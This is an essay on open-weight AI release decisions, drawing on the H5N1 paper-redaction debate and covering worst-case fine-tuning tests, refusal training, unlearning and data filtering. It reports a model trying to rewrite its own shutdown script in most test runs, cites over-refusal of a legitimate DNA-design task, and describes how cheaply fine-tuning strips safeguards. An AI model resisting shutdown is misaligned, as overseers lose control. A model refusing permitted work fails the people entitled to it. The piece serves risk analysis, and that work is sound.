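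The extra training achieved very little in cybersecurity. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and none of the models completed any exercise on a simulated computer network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract notice.

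OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold. The company judged that the release might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but would not significantly advance them, and it published the weights.

The test's flaws strengthen one of its answers and weaken the other. The rival open models received no comparable training, so their scores understate their worst case, and gpt-oss added less than the comparison suggests. This makes the answer to the second question more convincing. The answer to the first is less certain because the training data were limited and the tools simple. A better attacker might have got further, and the margin below High was probably small. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the test's methods, noted that o3 already exceeded the expert baseline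 on three of four biology tests. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

### What developers tested in 2026

The American company Thinking Machines Lab followed OpenAI's approach most closely when it released Inkling in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, a worst-case training study, and early access for four outside organisations. Of these, FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also asked whether Inkling might make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, for instance because it handles images and sound. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. This was a fairly easy case because Inkling was not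 at the frontier.

The harder cases involve Chinese companies. Hedlin lists four of their models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable with open weights.

Z.ai trained its model GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company announced it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls and gave selected security partners access. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking tests. It also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects, including parts of Linux. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI says the delay is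 the first he knows of that a Chinese laboratory has publicly justified on safety grounds.

Two weeks is enough for partners to find and report some flaws, but many organisations take longer to install updates. In late September, Anthropic published a report arguing that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it, but by then nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

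Moonshot moved faster with its Kimi K3 model, introducing it on 16 July and posting the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

DeepSeek has changed its approach the most, at least on paper. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for skipping safety testing on its V3.2 model, but accepted that the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company now approves hosted service and weight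 release separately, so a model may be approved for hosting but not for open release. DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service. When Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model in November, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without these filters and 12% with them.

The Yicai reporter Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each area of risk:

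| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Further analysis against "red lines" for unacceptable risk, strict safeguards, and approval by an internal ethics committee |
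| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and an internally documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

The policy is a few days old, and Liu says that nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

### How long a closed developer can hold out

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of ability. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of about three months. For cybersecurity, it estimated a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 the leading open model. The UK government's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in July.

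Open models may be further behind closed ones than public tests show. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that public questions end up in training data, which raises scores without a matching rise in ability.

The lag bears directly on r, the term in the waiting formula for the chance that someone else releases an equivalent anyway. Over several years r is close to 1 for almost any frontier model, so withholding one mainly buys time, and the useful figure is the chance that an equivalent appears before defenders have finished what they need the time for. A rough way to estimate it is to assume that an equivalent is equally likely to turn up in any month and takes on average as long as the measured lag, L. The chance that one appears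 within t months is then 1 − e^(−t/L), which gives these values of r:

| Lag used | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (general ability) | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 6.5 months (cybersecurity) | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 9 months (private tests) | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

In the earlier numerical example, which assumed that waiting was certain to reveal a danger, waiting was better than releasing as long as r was below about 0.56. On these figures, a closed developer should wait if defenders need no more than about three months, or about five for cybersecurity, and should otherwise release. It seems odd that the case for waiting weakens when defenders need longer. The reason is that the formula gives a delay no value if a rival's release cuts it short, though in reality two months of preparation out of six would still help. The table probably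 also overstates r for short waits, since a rival four months behind is unlikely to catch up in one.

These figures are for a developer at the closed frontier. For Thinking Machines Lab, r was close to 1 because comparable open models already existed. Nearly the opposite was true for Z.ai in August, since no open model matched GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity. Z.ai could point to closed models that were as good or better, but their hosts could monitor and ban users. For Z.ai, r depended on how soon another open developer would catch up and whether that developer would publish its weights.

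So r partly reflects the choices of a handful of companies. The measured lags come from a period when Chinese developers released their strongest models quickly and with few conditions. If DeepSeek does hold back an L3 model, or Z.ai's next delay is longer, r will fall for everyone, and "someone else will do it anyway" will become a weaker excuse.

### The ratchet

Suppose that in the computer crime example each new open model raises the number of successful attackers by a tenth. The first release raises it from 30 to 33, which any developer could call a small addition. Because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, the number reaches about 78 after ten releases, even though none of them failed its developer's own test.

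In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the gpt-oss decision rested on "a moving target" and on internal rules, without outside oversight. They add that within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Wallace and colleagues had themselves warned that a series of releases could push open models to High or beyond without any obvious jump, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

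The baseline for comparison has moved. In August 2025, OpenAI reassured readers about gpt-oss by using o3, a closed model, as a safe upper comparison. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scores 147 and gpt-oss scores 141. Kimi K2.6, whose weights Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 152. An open model had therefore probably overtaken o3 within eight months, though the error ranges overlap and the index measures general ability, not danger.

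A defender of marginal risk can reply that it is still the right test for a single release decision. Withholding a model that adds no risk would not make anyone safer, and it would deprive people of the model's benefits. The baseline has risen because the world has changed, and ignoring that would not lower it. Defences also improve between releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Concordia AI and Z.ai, allows for this by judging a model's abilities against society's capacity to absorb the harm, so the same model may be too dangerous one year and acceptable later.

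The reply is sound but incomplete, because the ratchet objection concerns what happens when everybody applies the test. The usual remedy is to add a fixed ceiling. OpenAI's first question served as one, as do DeepSeek's red lines. Tse and colleagues would suspend any release that crosses a red line, and they want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. They also think the threshold should be lower for open models than for hosted ones, because a developer has to assess what a skilled attacker could extract from the weights.

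A limit on what developers will release keeps each release from justifying the next only if most developers have one and cannot quietly raise it. Once a single company releases a model above the limit, the others can again say that their own release adds little to what is already available. DeepSeek's tiers have this weakness because a model classed as L2 drops to L1, and no longer goes to the committee, as soon as a competitor publishes a stronger one.

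### The case for release and the case for withholding

Outside researchers need weights for some of the most important safety work. To study how a model arrives at an answer, they have to inspect its internal calculations, which a hosted service does not normally show. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Researchers with the weights can also check a developer's claims about its model.

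Open weights also make companies compete, and they let hospitals and government offices run a model on their own machines without sending private data elsewhere. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open weights, according to Newsroom America. If AI becomes as important as its developers expect, it would also be dangerous for three or four companies to decide who may use it. A biologist could not have made a similar argument for publishing Fouchier's paper, because its benefits went mainly to specialists.

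But nobody can monitor, correct or withdraw copies of released weights. The best-documented harm so far is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it. People discovered only after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one such generator, that it could produce this material, and copies kept circulating after the model was withdrawn. Nothing comparable has happened with biological weapons. But as with the flu papers, a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk of a rare one, and any open models able to give serious help with such weapons would be too recent to have much of a record.

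A developer can get many of the benefits of full release by instead giving researchers special access or hosting the model cheaply. But researchers then depend on the company's permission, which is awkward when they want to criticise the company, and special access does little to reduce the concentration of power. I think, as most of these sources do, that the case for release is strong for models well behind the frontier and weakens as a model approaches the point where it could help a novice cause mass deaths.

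Some people whose greatest fear is that humans will lose control of much more powerful AI systems later argue that even some models past that point may be worth releasing. They accept that the harm could be terrible. If open models raised the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed perhaps 30 million people, by 0.3 percentage points, they would cause an average of 90,000 deaths a year. But if access to those models helped outside researchers make later systems safer and showed the public what AI could do, it might reduce the chance of a disaster that kills billions. Reducing the risk of eight billion deaths by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives on average.

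The arithmetic is valid, but the second figure is a guess, because nobody has measured how much open weights reduce the risk of losing control. Open weights could also increase that risk by speeding up AI research outside the big companies. The argument is weaker still if developers give safety researchers proper access to closed models. Accepting it also means exposing some people to a risk of death now for a benefit that may never come, and its supporters do not generally think a company should make that choice alone. Many of them would oppose open release once models could greatly speed up AI research or the design of new biological weapons.

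### Who judges

The developers have better evidence than the NSABB had. OpenAI built and measured something close to the dangerous version of its model, whereas the board never had a proper measurement of how severe or transmissible Fouchier's virus was. But the board had to consider benefits as well as risks, and neither of OpenAI's two questions is about the benefits of release.

The board was more independent than the OpenAI and DeepSeek groups, despite its ties to NIH, because its members worked for universities and other outside bodies. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is part of the company that made gpt-oss and wanted to release it. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, law and product, and it invites outside experts when it sees a need.

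Outside reviewers have had a narrow role. OpenAI asked METR to comment on the methods of the gpt-oss test, and accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether the company should release the weights. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR judged that the company had at least partly dealt with all six of the most urgent ones. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to a confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

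METR was able to publish its main remaining complaint, that OpenAI would not reveal its threshold for High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but shared neither the figures nor the reasons for them. Outsiders who see the model's scores therefore cannot check OpenAI's judgment about whether it reaches High.

The NSABB published its vote and the minority's reasons, so anyone could later compare the dissenters' doubts about surveillance with the cattle outbreak. OpenAI published the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion on gpt-oss without a vote or a minority opinion, so readers can't compare any doubts members may have had with later events.

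## Removing the dangerous part before release

In November 2011 the NSABB hoped the journals could cut the dangerous part of the flu papers and print the rest, which would avoid a choice between publishing the papers in full and suppressing them. Some developers of open-weight models now similarly try to release models that remain generally useful but can't help with weapons.

### What the board wanted cut

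The board wanted the journals to keep each paper's main conclusion and cut the methods and any results that would let someone repeat the work. CIDRAP News reported at the time that the board also asked for a fuller account of the research's goals and health benefits, and a description of the measures that protected laboratory staff and the public. Fouchier's group disagreed with the advice but had already sent *Science* a revised version when the government announced it. The editors of both journals held back because they first wanted to know how flu researchers with a good reason to see the missing details would get them. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported in January 2012 that no system for this existed.

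Fouchier had already described his experiment at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, and journalists had reported the general approach before the board finished its review. The full data were still only in the manuscripts, but an experienced virologist who had heard the talk needed that data less than a beginner did.

Redacting the two papers would also not have hidden a third route to the same result. According to Scientific American, the board learned while reviewing them that other work on H5N1 transmissibility was close to publication. A redaction policy would have had to cover that work and any later papers too.

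A redacted result is also hard to check. The journals' reviewers could have read the full version, but scientists trust a surprising result mainly because others can repeat it. Being able to repeat the work mattered more than usual here because people were still arguing about how dangerous the viruses were.

The main problem was that flu-monitoring laboratories wanted the same list of mutations that made the papers dangerous. No edit could remove the danger and still give those laboratories what they wanted, so the plan depended on sharing the list only with selected readers. The plan failed because this proved impractical.

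*Nature* has ruled out redaction in future, so it must either print a dangerous manuscript in full or reject it, and researchers can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. But the decision bound only *Nature*, and the following year another journal published two papers with a piece left out.

### The botulinum toxin papers

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a strain of the botulism bacterium. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health had isolated the strain from a sick infant. Botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins, antibodies that neutralise particular types of the toxin. Arnon's team believed that this strain produced a new type, which they called H, that no existing antitoxin would neutralise.

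The researchers described the toxin but withheld its gene sequence, which could have helped a skilled laboratory make it. They had consulted several US government agencies, and the journal waived its usual rule that authors put their sequences in a public database. They planned to publish the sequence once an antitoxin was available.

The sequence stayed secret for about fourteen months. Other laboratories examined the strain and found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, which removed the case for secrecy. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration published the strain's genome in December 2014, and the antitoxin results were published in 2015.

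Withholding worked here because almost none of the difficulties of the H5N1 case applied. The sequence was a single item that the authors could remove without spoiling the rest of the paper. One team had found the strain, and nobody could work out the sequence from general knowledge. The authors wanted to hold it back, so no one had to persuade or compel them. Few people needed it in the meantime, and everyone knew what would end the secrecy.

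Even so, the secrecy prevented outside specialists from fully checking the claim that had justified it, and that claim turned out to be wrong on the most important point, whether doctors had a treatment.

### Hiding an ability in the weights

A model's information about viruses is spread across billions of weights that also store its grammar and arithmetic, so a developer can't remove it the way an editor can delete a paragraph from a paper. The developer can try to change the weights after training, or can change the training data beforehand.

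Refusal training, the most common safeguard, teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. The developer trains a finished model on examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals, and testers then count how often it refuses similar requests. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave a set of models a biology task with obvious potential for misuse. Three hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused every time, while the open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 and a hosted model from Google seldom refused. Refusal training also makes models turn down legitimate work. Three of the Anthropic models refused more than half of the attempts at a DNA-design task that uses a standard laboratory technique.

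Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that refusal training leaves the underlying ability intact, and a little fine-tuning makes it accessible again. Relying on refusal training when releasing an open-weight model is like publishing the full flu paper with a note asking readers to skip the methods. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already posted thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to remove their safeguards.

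Unlearning is an attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model. The developer adjusts the weights so that hazardous topics produce scrambled internal signals, while the model processes other topics as before. Researchers usually test the result with multiple-choice questions on the hazardous topic. If the model does no better than random guessing, the unlearning seems to have worked. Scores on general tests usually fall only slightly, though scores on related subjects can fall more.

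But a model can fail a test either because it has lost the knowledge or because it still has the knowledge and can no longer retrieve it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) lists several ways researchers have restored apparently forgotten behaviour, including further training on harmless material. A hospital that fine-tuned an unlearned model on its discharge letters might accidentally restore what the developer had tried to remove.

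### Filtering the training data

In data filtering, the developer removes hazardous documents before training begins, because knowledge that a model never acquired cannot be hidden in its weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of this method on language models.

They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, and the models differed only in their training data. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program first searched each document for terms that are common in papers on dangerous biology. The strict filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of a higher-quality batch used at the end of training. A milder version used a second program to restore harmless documents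 to the final batch, so only 5% of that batch was removed. The two-stage screening used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of background knowledge related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test. They therefore made one version without the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and another in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. They showed no apparent loss in reading comprehension, common sense or general knowledge outside biology.

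One of the sample questions from WMDP-Bio is about which mutations appeared when H5N1 became airborne in a mammal. The NSABB had wanted that kind of detail cut. A filtered model has, in effect, been trained without the ferret papers and a good deal of other material.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on papers about it. Attackers can usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best methods that developers apply after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method close to unlearning that scrambles a model's internal signals on chosen topics.

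Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of ten thousand steps costs only about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, but they expect good training material to be in short supply. The WMDP test and the documents behind it cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

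The filtered models could also still make good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one, and better filters would not fix this. Circuit breaking helped because it interferes with the model's handling of the topic wherever the information comes from. A model with both safeguards resisted the widest range of attacks, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false biology, hoping the errors would displace accurate knowledge. This brought no clear benefit, and the models' scores on the hazardous questions sometimes rose.

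Filtering does not suit every kind of danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise facts to be good at virology and can learn them only from a small share of its documents, whereas it can be rude or compliant without any particular facts. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work in areas where dangerous and useful abilities are closely entwined, such as computer security. Much of what helps a model like GLM-5.3 find and repair software flaws also helps it find and exploit them. Casper and colleagues also mention that one filter tried on gpt-oss was ineffective, so the details of a filter matter.

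Several large developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Outsiders can therefore seldom judge the filtering. Readers of a redacted paper would have had much the same difficulty judging the redactions.

### Finer cuts

A document filter misses hazardous fragments in otherwise harmless documents, and models can learn from fragments. GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine to represent the forbidden subject and biology the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep.

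An unfiltered model could match the grasp of medical text of their largest finely filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about one seven-thousandth of the training. When they removed whole documents instead, an unfiltered model needed about one thirtieth of the training to match the result. The finely filtered model scored close to chance on medical exam questions. It lost a little in biology and nothing noticeable in other subjects. It also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, although some researchers had worried that a model ignorant of a subject could not learn to refuse questions about it.

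In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. At regular intervals during training, they used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They compared this with other methods on models of up to about a billion parameters, and the table gives the results for the largest size. The error scores show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at giving correct answers, so the aim is a high score in medicine, while a high score in biology is unwanted damage. The last column shows how much medical text it took for each model to match the unfiltered one at predicting such text.

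| Method | Added error in medicine | Added error in biology | Text needed to undo it (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 |

Someone who tested these models only on the day of release would have ranked unlearning first, because it left the model knowing the least about medicine. But undoing it took only 50% more text than undoing filtering alone. An ordinary test does not reveal whether an ability has been suppressed, as in unlearning, or prevented from forming, as in filtering.

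Suppression during training lasted about 20 times as long as document filtering, the best result of 2026 by that measure. But 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of fifteen books, and about 0.01% of the model's training data. In a longer attack, the suppressed model lost its advantage on medical questions over a model trained on finely filtered data. These figures can't be compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams used different models and texts and measured recovery differently.

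Roland and colleagues added small modules to a model and trained it so that virology papers, for example, mostly changed the virology module. Deleting that module then removed most of what the model had learned about virology. A version with 800 million parameters had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. At sizes up to 5 billion parameters, a model with a module deleted closely resembled one trained without that module's material. It resisted fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge about as well as a model trained on filtered data, and much better than a model that had been put through unlearning after training. However, the researchers tested this with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning.

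With this method, a developer could release the weights without the sensitive modules and keep the complete model on its own servers. This comes closer than any other technique to what the NSABB had in mind, which was a redacted version for the public and a full version for people with a reason to see it.

It is unclear how well filtering would work in much larger models. The largest language model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion. Rathi and Radford found that filtering creates a wider gap between filtered and unfiltered models as size increases, but that larger models need less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to close it. A model that learns quickly from a few examples may also learn more from the material the filter misses.

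### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Some models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose. They can predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein, which helps in designing drugs but could also help someone alter a virus. Developers usually release the weights of these models. Because the models don't hold conversations in which they could refuse a request, the main safeguard has been to leave certain sequences out of their training data. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without many viral proteins.

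These exclusions left both models performing poorly on viruses. Researchers measure this by testing how well a model predicts viral sequences it has not seen, and how closely its predictions about mutations match laboratory measurements. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that such results suggest a model needs data on dangerous viruses to become good at working with them.

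But the excluded data are public, and anyone with the weights can train the model on them. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on viral sequences of the kind its developers had excluded. After less than an hour of training on one high-end chip, the model predicted sequences from a species it had never seen about as well as it predicted harmless DNA, provided it had seen close relatives. It did much worse when it had seen only more distant relatives. A far longer run cut the model's uncertainty by only about a fifth for one family of viruses and made no significant difference for another.

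Predictions about mutations in human viruses improved too. After 29 hours of chip time, their correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is still weak, but it approached the score of an older, unfiltered protein model. Black and colleagues also retrained Evo 2 in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the retrained model was better at predicting withheld viral sequences and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

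Neither team could say how much of the lost ability had come back, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, solved this by training protein models of the same design with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for others, as intended. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

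Most of the losses were in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the unfiltered models had predicted best. For the family that includes influenza, the filter made almost no difference to predictions about mutations. With this model, a developer who left out viruses because of the risk of a flu pandemic would have gained very little.

Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance almost completely. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost less than $80. The smaller models cost even less. The retrained models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but that would matter little to someone interested in viruses. Maiwald and colleagues tested performance on prediction tasks, not the ability to cause harm, and nobody yet has a good way to estimate that ability from prediction scores.

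The researchers recognised that their conclusion might be an information hazard, a risk from the spread of true information. They published it because they thought people needed to know that the safeguard was weak, but withheld the models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code. The NSABB had wanted the ferret papers handled the same way. Withholding the materials was easier here because the warning is useful without them, whereas a flu laboratory could do little with the ferret papers' warning without knowing the mutations.

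### Who can fill the gap

Filtering comes closest to true redaction, since a filtered model, like a redacted paper, lacks the dangerous part. But in both cases the protection depends on how easily someone else can supply what was removed. A capable model is like the knowledgeable scientist the WHO panel had in mind, because it has learned so much else that it may need only a little new material. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the formal point that how little a model knows on release does not by itself determine how slowly it will learn.

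Restoring the missing part is also becoming easier. Fine-tuning used to require some programming skill, but *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, warns that AI systems can now help people remove the safeguards from open-weight biological models. GovAI concludes that leaving data out slows or deters people who would misuse a model but does not stop them.

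Filtering is still useful even if it only slows attackers down. A good filter will stop a person who downloads a model and simply asks it questions, and such people probably far outnumber those who would assemble a dataset and retrain the model. If the main worry is a malicious novice, filtering is a cheap precaution, and the experiments so far give little reason to think it does much harm to a language model's other abilities. But a safeguard that costs $50 or $80 to remove would hardly slow a well-funded attacker like the one in the gpt-oss test. A developer that cites filtering as a reason to release a dangerous model should therefore say which of these people it expects filtering to stop.

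Filtering training data would be a larger obstacle if the filtered material were scarce. Arnon's team could withhold the botulinum sequence because hardly anyone else had it. Most of what developers now filter out has been in journals and public databases for years, and it remains available there after they remove it from a model's training data. Filtering would stay effective much longer for unpublished data, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues want to control access to the most dangerous new pathogen data before it reaches the public databases.

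## Sharing only with approved people

The NSABB was willing to cut details from the flu papers because it expected the scientists who needed those details to get them by another route. When the US government announced the board's advice on 20 December 2011, it promised to create that route, but it never did.

### What the government promised

NIH wrote in the announcement, which the National Academies reprinted, that the government was working on a way to give people with a legitimate need secure access to the details. It meant the laboratories that monitor flu around the world and the researchers who study the virus. Fauci told reporters that any scientist with suitable credentials and a legitimate purpose would get the information, and that this was different from classifying it.

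NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) notes that both journals made their cooperation depend on this promise. CIDRAP News reported that Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, wanted a written plan covering every responsible scientist who requested the details for health or safety work.

Nobody had settled who would judge the requests. The security scholar John Steinbruner raised that question in *A system for redacted papers* while the papers were still awaiting publication, and predicted that they would not be the last to appear with details missing. A spokeswoman for *Science* mentioned the WHO as a possible channel. But the WHO panel that met in February 2012 could not say which organisation should control access, what applicants would have to show, or how to keep the details confidential once laboratories in many countries had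 them.

Gottron and Shea listed further gaps. Someone would have to store the details, assess scientists who applied years later, and punish people who passed the information on. Recipients would also want to publish work that built on what they had learned. For example, a laboratory that used the mutation list to design a better test for dangerous strains could hardly explain the test without revealing some of the list.

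The government already vets people who handle certain dangerous pathogens, and it could have built on that system. Gottron and Shea thought enough federal investment might overcome the practical problems. But the existing vetting controls physical access to viruses, mostly in American laboratories, and many of the people who needed the H5N1 data worked in the countries where the virus was circulating.

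### The legal cost of agreeing to secrecy

Export controls are laws that restrict sending other countries goods and know-how that could help make weapons. American controls cover many dangerous pathogens, but they exempt information produced by fundamental research. Gottron and Shea explain that research qualifies only if scientists would ordinarily publish it and share it widely, and nobody has required a security review before publication. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government is supposed to classify research it needs to keep secret and leave the rest unrestricted.

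The exemption therefore protects scientists only while they share their results openly. Alice Gast, the Lehigh University president who had helped lead a study of these laws, explained this in a National Public Radio report carried by GBH (2012). Researchers who agree to limit access lose the exemption, whatever their reason. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups had reluctantly accepted the board's request. American and Dutch export controls applied while their papers were on hold, so the researchers could no longer freely discuss the details with colleagues abroad.

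American law also counts sharing controlled data with a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. Once research loses the exemption, a professor may need a licence to show such data to a foreign student in the same laboratory.

When the board met in March 2012, foreign experts came to advise on the revised papers. The organisers needed special licences from the American and Dutch governments before these experts could read them. The experts saw only paper copies, which they had to hand back. This was manageable for a few invited guests at one meeting, but a permanent sharing system would have had to clear flu laboratories in dozens of countries, and clear them again as staff changed and new data arrived.

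Accounts differ on what officials told the board about the system at that meeting. Imperiale told National Public Radio that members had heard the system would not be possible. The NSABB recorded in its November draft that officials had not yet found a mechanism but were still exploring the idea. Both accounts could be true if officials were still working on the system but had no chance of finishing it in time for these two papers. In CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012), Imperiale called the lack of a system a major factor in the board's reversal.

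Board members who voted for and against publishing Fouchier's paper agreed that the country urgently needed a system for sharing such research only with approved people. In November the board described the kind of flu research that the system might cover. The work would have produced a strain that could soon do substantial harm, existing vaccines and drugs would be inadequate, and someone could misuse the results with little extra information and only readily available skills. But the board left the system's design to later discussions, and wrote that researchers still had only two choices, open publication or something as severe as classification.

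### The countries that supplied the viruses

The plan also threatened the sharing of virus samples, which flu monitoring depends on. Vaccine makers and health agencies need samples of the flu viruses circulating in each country, and governments used to send these to the WHO freely. David Heymann, then chairman of Britain's Health Protection Agency, told the National Academies that this broke down in 2007, when Indonesia's health minister asked for a formal agreement covering each virus the country provided. Someone who had followed the later negotiations said countries had learned that the WHO was passing their samples to vaccine companies, while the countries got nothing in return.

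In May 2011, after several years of negotiation, WHO members adopted a framework that put sharing viruses and sharing the resulting benefits on an equal footing. The United States requested redaction seven months later. Fouchier's virus was descended from an Indonesian sample, so the United States was proposing to decide who could see the results of research on another country's virus. Ten days after the request, the WHO warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine the framework. In March 2012, the majority of the NSABB also worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding useful health information.

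A sharing system could have met this objection by guaranteeing access to the countries that supplied viruses. But that would have meant giving the full mutation list to many more laboratories, and a leak from any one of them would have exposed all of it. Suppose that each laboratory has a 0.5% chance of leaking the list in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 10% with 20 laboratories and about 63% with 200. These numbers are invented, but they show why a system wide enough to be fair might not have stayed secure for long.

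### Letting people use a model without holding it

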